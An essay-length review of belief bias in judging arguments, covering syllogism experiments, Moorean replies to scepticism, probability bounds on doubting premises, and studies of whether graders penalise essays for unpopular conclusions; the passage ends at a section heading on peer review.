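# Belief bias in grading arguments: do graders mark down arguments for their conclusions?

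## Belief bias and how it is measured

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by the believability of its conclusion instead of by the support its premises give. Psychologists have studied it mainly with syllogisms, short arguments in which two premises and a conclusion relate three classes of thing. Take these premises:

- No addictive things are cheap.
- Some cigarettes are cheap.

Suppose nothing addictive is cheap and some cigarettes are cheap. It follows that some cigarettes are not addictive, since the cheap ones cannot be, but few people believe this conclusion. Almost everyone believes that some addictive things are not cigarettes, yet the premises do not imply it. If the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes, both premises could be true and every addictive thing would still be a cigarette.

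An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true, in which case its conclusion is also true. The argument that some cigarettes are not addictive is valid but unsound, because its premise that no addictive things are cheap is false. The argument that some addictive things are not cigarettes is invalid, even though its conclusion is true. A person shows belief bias by calling the valid argument invalid because its conclusion looks false, or by calling the invalid one valid because its conclusion looks true.

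Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, used both arguments (with "inexpensive" in place of "cheap") in the experiments that produced the figures textbooks usually give for the bias. The concern extends well beyond syllogisms. A philosophy teacher or a journal referee might give a good argument a low mark because most people reject its conclusion.

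### Early experiments

Wilkins published the earliest study in English of errors in syllogisms in 1928. According to Wallace's *Reasoning Ability in Subjects of High Intelligence* (1970), the test had four parts, which used the same logical forms with different material. One part used familiar words and conclusions that were neither obviously true nor obviously false, such as that all Mary's cats are black. Another part replaced the words with letters, and another used strange words such as "tuscambia". The remaining part used familiar words, but mostly gave valid arguments plainly false conclusions and invalid arguments plainly true ones. On the whole, students did best on the part with familiar words and neutral conclusions.

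That result mixes two kinds of content effect. A content effect is any change in reasoning performance that comes from what a problem is about while its logical form stays the same. One kind is belief bias, and the other is the extra difficulty of reasoning with letters, which has nothing to do with belief because nobody has opinions about X's and Y's. Psychologists also speak of a content effect in the Wason selection task, in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. Psychology in Action's *Psychology Classics* traces the discovery of this effect to 1971 and mentions that some attempts to repeat it failed.

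Janis and Frick (1943) isolated belief more cleanly in *The relationship between attitudes toward conclusions and errors in judging logical validity*. They gave 19 people a reasoning test and afterwards asked them whether they agreed with each conclusion. People made more errors on invalid arguments than on valid ones when they agreed with the conclusion, and more errors on valid arguments when they disagreed.

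A better-known study followed in 1944, in which Morgan and Morton claimed that personal convictions distort reasoning. Wallace finds little in it to rely on. Morgan and Morton never asked their subjects what they believed. Their emotionally charged arguments were much longer than the neutral ones, which used letters as terms. The charged arguments also contained words like "most" and "usually", which can lead a reader to judge how probable the conclusion is instead of whether it follows. Any of these differences could have changed the answers even if convictions had no effect, and a tester who writes philosophical arguments for and against a popular view could easily introduce all of them again.

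Wallace found a subtler fault in a 1946 experiment by Lefford, whose subjects scored far worse on charged syllogisms than on neutral ones. Wallace could guess how students of the time would have judged 13 of the 20 neutral conclusions, and in all 13 the truth of the conclusion matched the validity of the argument. Among the charged syllogisms, he found 11 likely mismatches and four likely matches. A subject who answered from belief alone would therefore have done well on the neutral syllogisms and badly on the charged ones.

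### The crossed design and its four rates

By 1983, Revlin and colleagues had argued that people often misread "All A are B" as if it also meant "All B are A". If so, some apparent belief bias was correct reasoning from misread premises. Evans and colleagues therefore used only premises that mean the same when reversed, such as "No A are B" and "Some A are B".

They then crossed validity with believability. Half the arguments were valid, and both the valid and the invalid ones included some believable and some unbelievable conclusions, as rated by people who took no part in the reasoning task. This solves Lefford's problem, because a reader who answers purely from belief gets exactly half the answers right, while one who answers purely from logic gets them all right. In the first experiment, each student judged one argument of each of the four kinds, set in a passage of about 80 words that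 resembled a newspaper article on a topic such as police dogs or smoking. The instructions told students to treat everything in the passage as true and to answer "yes" only if the conclusion necessarily followed.

The table gives the percentage of students who accepted the conclusion in each experiment by Evans and colleagues.

| Experiment | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
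|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (24 students) | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 |
| 2 (64 students) | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 |
| 3 (32 students) | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |
| Average, weighted by number of students | 89 | 56 | 71 | 10 |

Later writers usually quote only the averages. For example, Quayle and Ball's *Subjective Confidence and the Belief Bias Effect in Syllogistic Reasoning* (1997) gives 89, 56, 71 and 10, citing a 1993 book by Evans, Newstead and Byrne. The 1983 paper does not report those four numbers, but they match the averages of its three experiments weighted by size.

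Three quantities come out of the averages:

- **Effect of logic.** Students accepted 72.5 per cent of valid arguments (the mean of 89 and 56) and 40.5 per cent of invalid ones (the mean of 71 and 10), a difference of 32 points.
- **Effect of belief.** They accepted 80 per cent of believable conclusions and 33 per cent of unbelievable ones, a difference of 47 points.
- **Interaction.** Believability moved acceptance by 61 points when the argument was invalid (71 minus 10) and by 33 points when it was valid (89 minus 56). The gap between those two effects is 28 points.

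So on average, these students responded to logic, but less than they responded to belief. In the first experiment, however, they accepted believable conclusions equally often whether or not the conclusions followed logically, and in the third, the interaction fell just short of statistical significance. Psychologists also dispute whether the interaction reflects reasoning or only response bias, a general readiness to say yes.

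The largest error in the table is accepting bad arguments for believable conclusions, which happened 71 per cent of the time. The error that would hurt a student who defends an unpopular view is rejecting good arguments for unbelievable conclusions, which happened 44 per cent of the time. A grader could make either error without the other, so a department that found its graders too kind to bad essays for popular conclusions would still need to check whether they were unfair to good essays for unpopular ones.

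The 1983 design had no neutral conclusions for comparison, so its error rates can also mislead about whether belief raises acceptance of believable conclusions or lowers acceptance of unbelievable ones. Quayle and Ball describe a 1990 study by Evans and Pollard that did include neutral conclusions. People rated unbelievable conclusions lower than neutral ones, while believable and neutral conclusions did not differ reliably. Quayle and Ball's own experiment, which included neutral conclusions such as "Some teachers are not poets", suggested the same pattern. If that is right, people wrongly accept many invalid syllogisms whatever the subject because invalidity is hard to spot, and belief bias is mostly a tendency to reject conclusions they disbelieve. The fall from 89 to 56 would then be a better guide to the bias than the 71.

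The disbelief that produced this fall was also rather mild. On a seven-point scale, the raters put the believable conclusions near the top, but the unbelievable ones averaged only about a point below the middle. Philosophers might rate a conclusion they find repugnant much lower, but they also meet strange conclusions often and perhaps mind them less.

These figures don't show which individuals are biased. In the third experiment each student judged two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, and Evans and colleagues found the two answers practically unrelated. Of the 16 students who accepted one argument, nine accepted the other, and of the 16 who rejected it, eight accepted the other. Logic and belief seem to conflict within each reader, and which one prevails varies from argument to argument. Measuring one person's bias therefore requires several items. *How does reasoning influence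 intentionality attribution in the case of side effects?* uses eight syllogisms in which logic and belief conflict and counts the correct answers, but this count cannot separate a biased reader from one who is bad at logic. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* uses a better score, which pairs each conflicting syllogism with one in which logic and belief agree and counts a response as biased only if the person gets the conflicting item wrong and its partner right. With four pairs the scale is still coarse, and a person who answered by tossing a coin would score one out of four on average.

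### Explanations, and what they predict for an unhurried grader

Deadline pressure is an obvious possible cause of belief bias. Whether a grader with an afternoon to mark ten essays would avoid the bias depends on why it occurs.

In the **selective scrutiny** account, belief comes before any reasoning. *Understanding responses of people with ASD in diverse reasoning tasks*, a study of reasoning in people with autism, describes a procedure in which people accept an argument if its conclusion is believable and check its validity only if it is not. This explains why validity matters more for unbelievable conclusions. Taken literally, though, the procedure would always give correct answers for arguments with unbelievable conclusions, yet the students in the 1983 study wrongly rejected 44 per cent of the valid ones. It also implies that validity makes no difference when conclusions are believable,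 but the students accepted an average of 89 per cent of those arguments when they were valid and 71 per cent when they were invalid.

An unhurried grader who works this way checks the essays they disagree with closely and accepts the others with little scrutiny. Extra checking does no harm to a valid syllogism, but it could lower an essay's grade, because nearly every essay has some real fault and a grader who looks harder finds more of them. Evans and colleagues draw a similar comparison with a 1979 study by Lord, Lepper and Ross, in which people accepted research at face value when they liked its results and criticised its methods when they did not.

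According to the **misinterpreted necessity** account, as described in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, people first work out how the conclusion relates to the premises. Belief affects their answer only if they find that the premises allow the conclusion without requiring it. The right answer is then "does not follow", but people with a shaky grasp of logical necessity are unsure what to say and go by whether the conclusion is true.

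This account predicts that the interaction should vanish when the premises contradict the conclusion, because there is then no uncertainty for belief to resolve. The premises about cigarettes, for example, leave open whether some addictive things are not cigarettes, but they contradict the claim that all cigarettes are addictive. Quayle and Ball report that Newstead and colleagues confirmed this prediction in 1992. Evans and colleagues found a weaker hint of support. The interaction was 23 points in their third experiment, which used instructions that stressed "if, and only if", compared with 38 and 29 in the first two. The account does not explain why belief also affects judgments of valid arguments, whose conclusions necessarily follow from their premises.

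Teaching would help a grader who misunderstands logical necessity, but more time would not. On this account, someone trained in logic should show little belief bias on textbook syllogisms. The bias may still affect how they grade philosophical essays, because many arguments in those essays support a conclusion without proving it, and this is where the account says belief influences judgment.

According to **mental-model theory**, belief affects the reader midway through reasoning. The reader imagines a situation in which the premises are true and checks whether the conclusion is true in it. For the cigarette premises, the obvious situation contains expensive addictive things and, separately, cheap cigarettes, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. Since the reader already believes this conclusion, they accept it without looking further. If the conclusion had been unbelievable, they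 would have imagined other situations, perhaps the one in which all addictive things are expensive cigarettes, and found the counterexample.

A valid argument has no counterexample, so a reader who searches properly for one will end up accepting the argument. Yet belief affects even simple valid syllogisms. To explain this, mental-model theorists have had to add a step in which people filter out unbelievable conclusions, and Quayle and Ball consider that step ad hoc. They prefer a version based on working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind at once. On this account, valid arguments need only one mental picture and invalid ones need several, so people lose track of the invalid ones and fall back on belief. In their experiment, people were more confident about their answers to valid problems than to invalid ones, whether or not they believed the conclusion. The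 two accounts in which readers accept believable conclusions early had predicted no such difference when the conclusion was believable. If working memory limits how well people judge arguments, graders with time, pencil and paper should do better whether or not they agree with the conclusion.

**Dual-process accounts** divide thinking into a quick, automatic kind that takes in content and context (System 1) and a slower, effortful kind that can set content aside (System 2). *How to Get Rid of the Belief Bias* describes the error as relying on System 1 and failing to use System 2. The best evidence it cites is a correlation between relying less on prior belief in these problems and having both higher scores on the SAT, an American college entrance test, and a more open-minded style of thinking. On this view, the bias should shrink when graders have time to use System 2 and are able and willing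 to do so.

How the two kinds of thinking combine is less settled. Stupple and Ball (2008), in *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning*, found more belief bias on complex problems than on simple ones, which selective scrutiny does not predict. They favour a model in which logical and belief-based processing run in parallel and people need time to resolve any conflict they notice. An essay is far more complex than any syllogism in these experiments, so their result gives no reason to expect less belief bias in grading.

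These theories explain least well the error that matters most to someone who writes an unpopular essay, which is rejecting a valid argument for an unbelievable conclusion. In their plain forms, selective scrutiny and mental models both imply that a careful reader ends up accepting such an argument, and misinterpreted necessity doesn't address valid arguments. Yet the students in the 1983 study rejected 44 per cent of the valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, even though they had no deadline and had been told to take their time and be sure of the answer.

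Some of those students thought aloud, and Evans and colleagues sorted their comments by whether the premises came before the conclusion, after it or not at all. On valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, students who mentioned only the conclusion rejected the argument 70 per cent of the time. The rate was 48 per cent for those who went from the conclusion to the premises, and 30 per cent for those who went from the premises to the conclusion. The students chose their own order, so considering the premises first may be a sign of careful reasoning rather than its cause. Evans and colleagues also suspect that many comments focused on the conclusion were rationalisations of a verdict the student had already reached. An unhurried grader has more time to rationalise a verdict as well as to reason about the argument.

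### From accepting a syllogism to marking an essay

*When fast logic meets slow belief* (Trippas, Thompson and Handley, 2016) reports that people judge arguments with believable conclusions more favorably in both formal and informal reasoning, whether the argument is strong or weak. Philosophy graders probably share this bias, but the finding doesn't show how strongly. The students in the 1983 study had little or no practice with syllogisms, and the unbelievable conclusions they were given contradicted common knowledge or even the meaning of a word ("Some millionaires are not rich people"). In philosophy, some able people usually defend an unpopular conclusion, and the grader may well have taught their work.

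The task differs too, because an essay leaves premises unstated. Suppose a student writes that factory farming is wrong because it causes enormous suffering for a small gain in pleasure. The argument is not valid as it stands, so the grader has to supply the missing premise. A sympathetic grader supplies the principle that it is wrong to cause great suffering for a trivial benefit. An unsympathetic one supplies the principle that it is always wrong to cause suffering, and takes marks off because surgery is a counterexample. Neither has made a mistake that could be detected with the 1983 answer key. Graders also have to judge whether the premises are true, whereas students in the experiments were told to assume they were.

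Graders mark essays on several criteria, such as clarity, structure and the handling of objections, and a grader's disbelief in the conclusion might affect only one of them. A department would want to know the conclusion penalty, which is the number of marks an argument loses because of its conclusion on criteria that the conclusion should not affect. This penalty can be hard to detect from the total mark alone.

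A drop of 33 percentage points in the share of people who say "yes" does not translate into any particular number of marks on a graded scale. An average penalty in marks also doesn't show how the penalties are distributed. A grader who takes two marks off every essay with an unpopular conclusion has the same average penalty as one who takes twenty marks off one in ten of them.

Some graders are now model judges, which are language models prompted or trained to score texts. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it. The crossed design works for model judges as well as for people, because it needs only arguments and verdicts. The explanations are harder to apply to models, because limited working memory and a reluctance to look for counterexamples are hypotheses about people. A model might have the same four acceptance rates for other reasons.

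## When a conclusion may count against an argument

Marking an argument down for its conclusion is not always a mistake. Philosophy graders, unlike the students in the 1983 experiments, usually have to judge whether the premises are true. If a valid argument has a false conclusion, at least one of its premises is false, so a grader with strong reason to reject the conclusion also has reason to doubt the premises. Whether this excuses a low mark depends on how strong the reason is and on which criterion the grader is marking.

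### Moore's reply to the sceptic

The philosopher G. E. Moore made this way of reasoning famous in his reply to sceptics, who deny that we know anything about the world outside our minds. A modern sceptic might argue as follows:

- I do not know that I am not a brain in a vat, with a computer feeding me false experiences.
- If I do not know that, I do not know that I have hands.
- So I do not know that I have hands.

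The argument is valid, and both premises are hard to refute. But a follower of Moore is more certain that they know they have hands than that both premises are true, so they conclude that one of the premises is false, though they may be unable to say which.

Kelly defends this response in *Faits mooréens et révision des croyances, ou le sceptique peut-il gagner ?*, the French translation of his 2005 paper "Moorean Facts and Belief Revision". Following David Lewis, he defines a Moorean fact as something we know better than we know the premises of any philosophical argument against it. If a reader studies the sceptic's argument and finds nothing wrong with it, either it has no flaw or it has one that the reader is not informed or clever enough to find. Moore's followers think a hidden flaw is always the better explanation when the argument is against a Moorean fact. Kelly admits that this is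 hard to distinguish from dogmatism, though he thinks it would be an unusually modest kind, since it rests on the reader's own limitations. He adds that sceptics, who distrust appearances everywhere else, have to trust the appearance that their argument is flawless.

Kelly's argument is about what to believe, and it doesn't imply that the sceptic deserves a low mark. He quotes the philosopher David Armstrong, who was certain that things move and that Zeno's arguments against motion should persuade nobody. Armstrong still admired the arguments, and thought that after 2,500 years philosophers had perhaps not fully understood them. A grader could likewise be sure that an essay's conclusion is false and still give the essay an excellent mark. And a grader who only suspects a hidden flaw can't tell the student what to correct.

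Students rarely defend conclusions that contradict anything as secure as the belief that people have hands. Most people reject the claims that having children is wrong and that the rich must give away most of their income, but able philosophers have defended both. A grader needs a better reason than unpopularity to give such a claim almost no chance of being true.

Rinard, in *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense*, argues that philosophical argument can overturn even the most secure common-sense beliefs. She starts with a case where nearly everyone agrees that science has overturned common sense. We ordinarily think that if a piano recital and a baseball game happen at the same time, this is simply a fact. According to special relativity, it is true in some frames of reference and false in others, and no frame is the correct one. A rival "neo-Lorentzian" theory, in which one frame is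 correct, makes all the same predictions, so no experiment forces us to accept special relativity. Most scientists prefer special relativity because it is simpler. They therefore trust a philosophical principle, that we should prefer simpler theories, more than they trust the common-sense belief. If one philosophical principle can be that secure, Rinard argues, others could be too, and an argument made entirely of such principles could overturn common sense.

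She thinks one sceptical premise is at least as plausible as the preference for simplicity, though she does not claim that the sceptic wins. The premise is that seeming to see a hand is no evidence that you have one, because a brain in a vat would have the same experience. She accepts that a critic might reply that our knowledge of our hands is more secure than our belief about simultaneity ever was. But readers have to make that comparison premise by premise, and cannot dismiss the argument just because they dislike its conclusion. *Skeptics Can Win (But Almost Never Will)* (Pickavance, 2011) also argues that Kelly's criticism of scepticism fails.

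A philosophy department can mark essays without settling this dispute. The two sides disagree about how much a conclusion should lower a reader's confidence in the premises, but neither view gives a grader reason to think that an essay is badly organised or hard to follow.

### How much doubt the premises must carry

Under probability theory, a grader who doubts the conclusion of a valid argument must have at least as much total doubt about its premises. The uncertainty of a claim is one minus its probability, so a claim with a probability of 0.9 has an uncertainty of 0.1. In a valid argument, the uncertainty of the conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of the premises. Adams and Levine call this an elementary theorem. Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, credits Ernest Adams with first recognising its importance, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's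 *Logic and Probability* (2013) traces the proof to Patrick Suppes in 1966.

Edgington explains it with a matchbox. Two broken matches, 0.9 and 0.8 times as long as the box, have to lie lengthwise inside it. Their lengths add up to 1.7, so they must overlap by at least 0.7. In the same way, if two premises have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the probability that both are true is at least 0.7. When both are true, so is the conclusion of a valid argument, so the conclusion also has a probability of at least 0.7. Its uncertainty is at most 0.3, which is the sum of 0.1 and 0.2. For three premises, with *u* for uncertainty, the rule is:

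*u*(conclusion) ≤ *u*(premise 1) + *u*(premise 2) + *u*(premise 3)

Suppose a grader gives the conclusion of a valid three-premise argument a probability of 0.05. The conclusion's uncertainty is then 0.95, so the uncertainties of the premises must add up to at least 0.95, an average of at least 0.317 each. The average probability of the premises is therefore at most about 0.68. The grader could give all three premises 0.68, or could give two of them 0.99 and the third 0.07. Only doubt about premises that the argument needs counts toward this total, so doubting a remark in the essay that the argument could do without doesn't count.

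The more premises there are, the less a grader has to doubt each one. With ten premises, the average probability could be as high as 0.905, so a grader can find every step of a long argument plausible and still reject its conclusion. This is a problem for one step in Rinard's reasoning, where she says that an argument is only as strong as its weakest premise, and that a philosophical argument succeeds if each premise is more secure than the belief the argument attacks. Someone could coherently give a common-sense belief a probability of 0.85 and each of ten premises against it a probability of 0.9. They could not do this with only three premises, so her point still holds for short arguments.

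The theorem doesn't determine which opinion the grader should change. A grader who gives each of three premises a probability of 0.9 and the conclusion 0.05 has to lower the probabilities of the premises, raise that of the conclusion, or do some of both. Suppose they formed these opinions before noticing that the premises imply the conclusion, and treated all four claims as independent. They now have to rule out the possibility that the premises are all true and the conclusion false, which had a probability of about 0.69 (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95). After they rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1, each premise falls from 0.9 to about 0.67, and the conclusion rises from 0.05 to about 0.16. The premises become less credible, as Moore's followers would expect, but the conclusion also becomes about three times as probable. A grader whose opinion of the conclusion never changes therefore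 cannot use this calculation to defend a low mark for the premises.

The calculation also requires a valid argument. In Edgington's example, Mary is 90 per cent likely to get a higher mark than John on a test, and John is 80 per cent likely to get a higher mark than Sue, so Mary must be at least 70 per cent likely to get a higher mark than Sue. In a tennis tournament, however, Mary could be likely to beat John, and John likely to beat Sue, while Mary had no chance against Sue. A grader who finds that an essay's conclusion doesn't follow from its premises can reject the conclusion without doubting the premises.

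People rarely have exact probabilities for philosophical claims, and Edgington warns against relying on small numerical differences. Graders can still use the rough result that a short valid argument for an incredible conclusion must have at least one doubtful premise, while a long one may have no premise that is doubtful on its own.

### When prior belief may affect judgments of evidence

Many philosophical arguments support a conclusion without proving it, so the theorem about valid arguments does not apply to them. Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford have developed an account of such arguments based on Bayes' rule, a formula for how evidence should change the probability of a claim. The reader updates the odds they gave the claim beforehand by multiplying them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

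If an argument offers evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10, a reader who began by giving the conclusion a probability of 0.5 should end at about 0.91, and one who began at 0.05 should end at about 0.34. Given that starting point, the second reader is right to still think the conclusion is probably false, but both readers can agree that the argument is strong because they agree on the likelihood ratio. A grader marking how well the premises support the conclusion should go by that ratio, because asking "Am I convinced?" also brings in the grader's starting opinion. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009) list fit with prior beliefs among the things psychologists have found to affect persuasion, but a student has no control over what the grader believed before reading the essay.

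Prior belief can also affect how good evidence seems. Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, ran an experiment with advanced graduate students in the sciences and surveyed practising scientists on opposite sides of a controversy. Both groups rated research reports higher in quality when the reports agreed with their prior beliefs. Among the students, the size of this effect depended on the strength of those beliefs.

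Some of this marking down may be reasonable. Suppose half the studies in a field are careful and reach the right answer 90 per cent of the time, and the rest are careless and reach it half the time. A reader thinks a hypothesis has a 5 per cent chance of being true, and then a study supports it. By this reader's estimate, a careful study would support the hypothesis 14 per cent of the time (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1), and a careless one 50 per cent of the time. The reader should therefore lower the probability that the study was careful from 50 per cent to about 22 per cent. A reader who had given the hypothesis a 95 per cent chance should raise it to about 63 per cent. Two readers can therefore rate the same study very differently without either making a mistake.

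This defence works because readers cannot see how carefully the researchers worked and have to infer it from the result. A grader can check most of the work in a philosophical essay because it is on the page. The defence therefore applies to philosophy mainly when an essay relies on something the grader can't check, such as an unfamiliar experiment on moral intuitions.

### Marks that the conclusion should not change

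An argument can be valid even if its conclusion is false, so disbelief in the conclusion is no reason to take marks off for validity. But someone reading a "proof" that 1 equals 2 can be sure it contains a mistake before noticing that one step divides by zero. An incredible conclusion can likewise be a good reason to recheck the reasoning in a long philosophical argument. The grader should still find the mistake before deducting marks for it, and should check essays they agree with just as thoroughly.

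Graders can disguise an unfair deduction for validity as a fair one for the premises. Anyone can make an argument valid by adding the premise "if the other premises are true, the conclusion is true". A grader who dislikes the conclusion can then reject this added premise, and the deduction will look like ordinary doubt about a premise. This would be harder if graders had to agree on what an essay's premises were before judging whether they were true.

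Clarity is a simpler case, because being false doesn't make a sentence harder to understand. Grading how an essay handles objections takes more care, since the conclusion affects which objections the essay should discuss. An essay that defends an incredible claim without admitting that it seems incredible has left out something important. But once the student has raised an objection and replied to it, the quality of the reply depends on how well it answers the objection, not on the conclusion. A grader who demands answers to every obvious objection to an unpopular view should demand the same of essays that defend popular ones.

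People can separate the quality of an argument from their opinion of its conclusion, at least in easy cases. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, collected 951 criticisms of positions on topics such as ethics and the philosophy of mind and rated each one separately for strength, correctness, clarity and other qualities. One of the positions is an argument that claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises:

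- One of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
- All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
- So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

Two of the criticisms conclude that the argument fails to do this. According to one, the first premise already makes a moral claim, but that premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. According to the other, the second premise makes a moral claim, because it implies that we ought to do whatever she thinks we ought to do. Three raters gave the first criticism overall scores of 0.05 or less and the second 0.95 or more, on a scale from 0 to 1. The raters evidently agreed that the argument fails but still rejected a bad reason for saying so. However, this is a single example chosen for illustration, and people don't have strong feelings about whom Bertie should marry.

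### Double counting

A grader double counts when one doubt about the conclusion lowers several marks. Suppose an essay would earn 16 out of 20 on each of five criteria, for a total of 80. The grader thinks the conclusion is very probably false and takes four marks off for the premises, leaving 76. That deduction may be reasonable. But if the grader also takes off four marks each for the handling of objections, depth and overall persuasiveness because of the same doubt, the total falls to 64. At many British universities a first-class mark starts at 70, so the essay would no longer get a first. Each deduction looks small, and the grader could probably justify it with a plausible comment.

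The same thing can happen within a single criterion. In the three-premise example, the premises had to share a total uncertainty of at least 0.95. A grader who finds the conclusion absurd might infer that all three premises are almost certainly false and give each a probability of 0.05. Their total uncertainty would then be 2.85, three times that minimum. There may be independent reasons to doubt all three premises, but the grader would have to give them.

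Readers of research can also double count. The reader who gave the hypothesis a probability of 0.05 should raise it to about 0.11 after seeing the study, a figure that already allows for the possibility that the study was careless. If they first decide that the study was probably careless because its result is surprising, and then discount the result because the study was probably careless, they use their disbelief twice and arrive at about 0.07.

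Overlapping criteria make double counting easier. Cooper and colleagues rated both how central an issue is to the position being criticized and how successfully the criticism attacks it. It was often unclear which rating should reflect a particular weakness, so they multiply the two when comparing language models with human raters. A mark for "overall persuasiveness" overlaps with every other criterion, so a grader who has already lowered the premises mark can easily lower this one for the same reason.

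### What a test can use as its standard

Looking for sound arguments that received low marks cannot show whether graders are unfair to an unpopular conclusion if that conclusion is disputed. A sound argument has a true conclusion, so anyone who knew the argument was sound would already have settled the dispute. Cooper and colleagues make a similar point about philosophical questions in general, for which nobody has an answer key or an agreed method of producing one. They think people can agree more easily about arguments than about conclusions. They find this hard to justify in theory, but point out that opponents in a philosophical debate often agree on which arguments are important.

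A tester therefore needs a standard that people can apply without knowing whether the conclusion is true. One is validity, which the tester can check by writing out the argument and seeing whether each step follows. Another is planted flaws, where the tester puts a definite mistake into an argument, such as using a word in two senses, and sees whether graders take off as many marks for it when the conclusion is popular as when it is unpopular. Validity is a low standard, since a trivial argument can meet it, and planted flaws only test for the mistakes the tester thought of.

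Under either standard, the tester has to mark the truth of the premises separately or tell graders to assume that the premises are true. Otherwise, a lower total for an unpopular conclusion might come from reasonable doubt about the premises rather than from a penalty for the conclusion.

| Criterion | May the conclusion affect the mark? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Truth of the premises | Yes, but only once | If the argument is valid and the conclusion is probably false, at least one premise is probably false. |
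| Defence of the premises | Partly | A grader may expect more support for a premise with improbable consequences, but the support is no weaker because of them. |
| Validity | No | Whether the conclusion follows does not depend on whether it is true. Disbelief is only a reason to check again. |
| Strength of support, where the argument falls short of proof | No | Readers who start with different opinions can agree on how far the evidence should move them. |
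| Clarity and structure | No | A false claim can be as easy to follow as a true one. |
| Accuracy about other philosophers' views | No | The grader can check what those philosophers wrote. |
| Handling of objections | Only in deciding which objections the essay should discuss | The quality of a reply depends on the objection and the reply. |
| Reliability of studies that the essay cites | Yes, if the grader cannot check them | A very surprising result is some evidence of a careless study. |
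| Originality | No | An unpopular conclusion may be old, and a student may find a new argument for a popular one. |
| Overall persuasiveness | Yes, which makes it a poor criterion | It depends on what the grader believed beforehand and repeats doubts already counted under the premises. |

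## How human graders treat conclusions they reject

No published experiment seems to have asked philosophy instructors to mark matched pairs of arguments, which are alike in form, length and quality but have conclusions that differ in popularity. The nearest evidence comes from student grades, peer review of scientific papers, and ratings of short arguments about public issues. Researchers have mostly found little or no political penalty in student grades, but clear penalties in peer review and argument ratings. Teachers may mark more fairly than reviewers do, but the studies also measured different things, which could explain the difference.

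### Grades for students and their essays

The political scientists Paul Musgrave and Mark Rom published the experiment closest to essay marking in 2015. They looked for signs of partisan bias in the grades that teaching assistants at a variety of institutions gave a set of anonymous undergraduate essays, and concluded that the evidence for bias was much weaker than activists claimed. Because the essays were anonymous, knowing a student could not affect the grade, so the experiment is a better guide to essay marking than any comparison of grade averages. But it tested whether graders favour one side of American party politics, and each side has millions of supporters. Graders might be harsher on a conclusion that nearly everyone in their department rejects.

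Scholars interpret the evidence differently even on party politics. Shafranek (2020) cites a 2014 article by the same two researchers to support the claim that partisans may favour their own side or discriminate against the other in academic settings.

Kemmelmeier, Danielson and Basten (2005), in *What's in a grade?*, compared the politics and grades of 3,890 students over four years at a large American public university. The students had placed themselves on a five-point scale from far left to far right before their first semester. The researchers took grades from the registrar's records and controlled for SAT scores and background, including parents' income and education. They found no link between conservatism and grades in sociology, women's studies, education and similar courses. In economics and business, conservative students got slightly higher grades than liberal ones.

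Among students who took economics or business courses in all four years, each step to the right on the scale was associated with a cumulative average 0.07 to 0.15 grade points higher, depending on the year. A full letter grade is one point, so a "conservative" student, two steps to the right of a "liberal" one, would be ahead by 0.15 to 0.29 of a letter grade. Kemmelmeier and colleagues also report a gap of about one and a half letter grades by the end of college among students who took both kinds of course. That estimate deserves little weight because it comes from 104 students, only nine of whom took both kinds every year.

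By contrast, two earlier studies found that students with more racist attitudes had lower grades if they majored in subjects like sociology. But those studies used overall grade averages, which include courses outside the major, and did not control for test scores.

Kemmelmeier and colleagues did not vary the student's identity or the conclusion of any essay. They could not tell whether the graders knew a student's politics, or whether the student's work expressed those politics. Much of the work in accounting and finance has a numerical answer, so disagreement with an essay's conclusion probably does not explain the conservative advantage there.

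A larger study by Woessner and colleagues found a small gap in the other direction. According to the American Educational Research Association's summary, *Is Collegiate Political Correctness Fake News?*, the data covered more than 7,200 undergraduates. Other things being equal, the most liberal student would be 0.16 points ahead of the most conservative one on a seven-point scale. The researchers suspect the gap is due more to liberal students fitting in better at college than to biased grading.

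Grade averages are a poor way to detect a conclusion penalty, even a large one. If a student loses ten marks for defending an unpopular conclusion in one of twenty pieces of work, their average falls by only half a mark. Students can also avoid the penalty by hiding what they think. The sociologist Musa al-Gharbi, in *(Why) Liberal Faculty Don’t Discriminate Against Conservative Students in Grading*, notes that many right-leaning students censor themselves because they fear for their grades. If every student who would have lost marks does this, the records will show no penalty.

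Professors' grading can also differ with their politics for reasons unrelated to what students argue. Bar and Zussman (2012), in *Partisan Grading*, used voter registration records to identify Republican and Democratic professors at an elite American university. Compared with their Democratic colleagues, the Republicans gave a less equal spread of grades and gave Black students lower grades relative to white students. A researcher who found that conservative students did better under Republican professors would have to rule out such general differences in grading before attributing the result to the students' conclusions.

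Experiments give clearer evidence that irrelevant information can sway experienced graders. For *Preventing halo bias in grading the work of university students*, Malouff and colleagues (2014) recruited 159 academics and other graders, who had marked an average of 1,328 written assignments each. Some watched a video of a student giving a poor talk in casual clothes, others watched the same student give a good talk in smarter clothes, and a third group saw no talk. All then marked the same short email by the student, with instructions to assume that its content was fine and to mark only the quality of the writing.

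Graders who had seen the good talk gave the email 3.4 more marks out of 100 than those who had seen the poor one, a difference of 0.36 standard deviations. The evidence is fairly weak, because the difference was statistically significant only with a one-tailed test and after the researchers moved three extreme marks closer to the rest. But an earlier experiment with psychology graders found a similar gap of 4.2 marks.

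Malouff and colleagues varied the grader's impression of the student but not the conclusion being graded. Their result is still relevant to whether graders penalize conclusions they reject, because a student's bad talk does not make that student's email harder to read. If disliking a conclusion works the same way, it could lower an essay's mark for clarity.

### Reviews of research with identical methods

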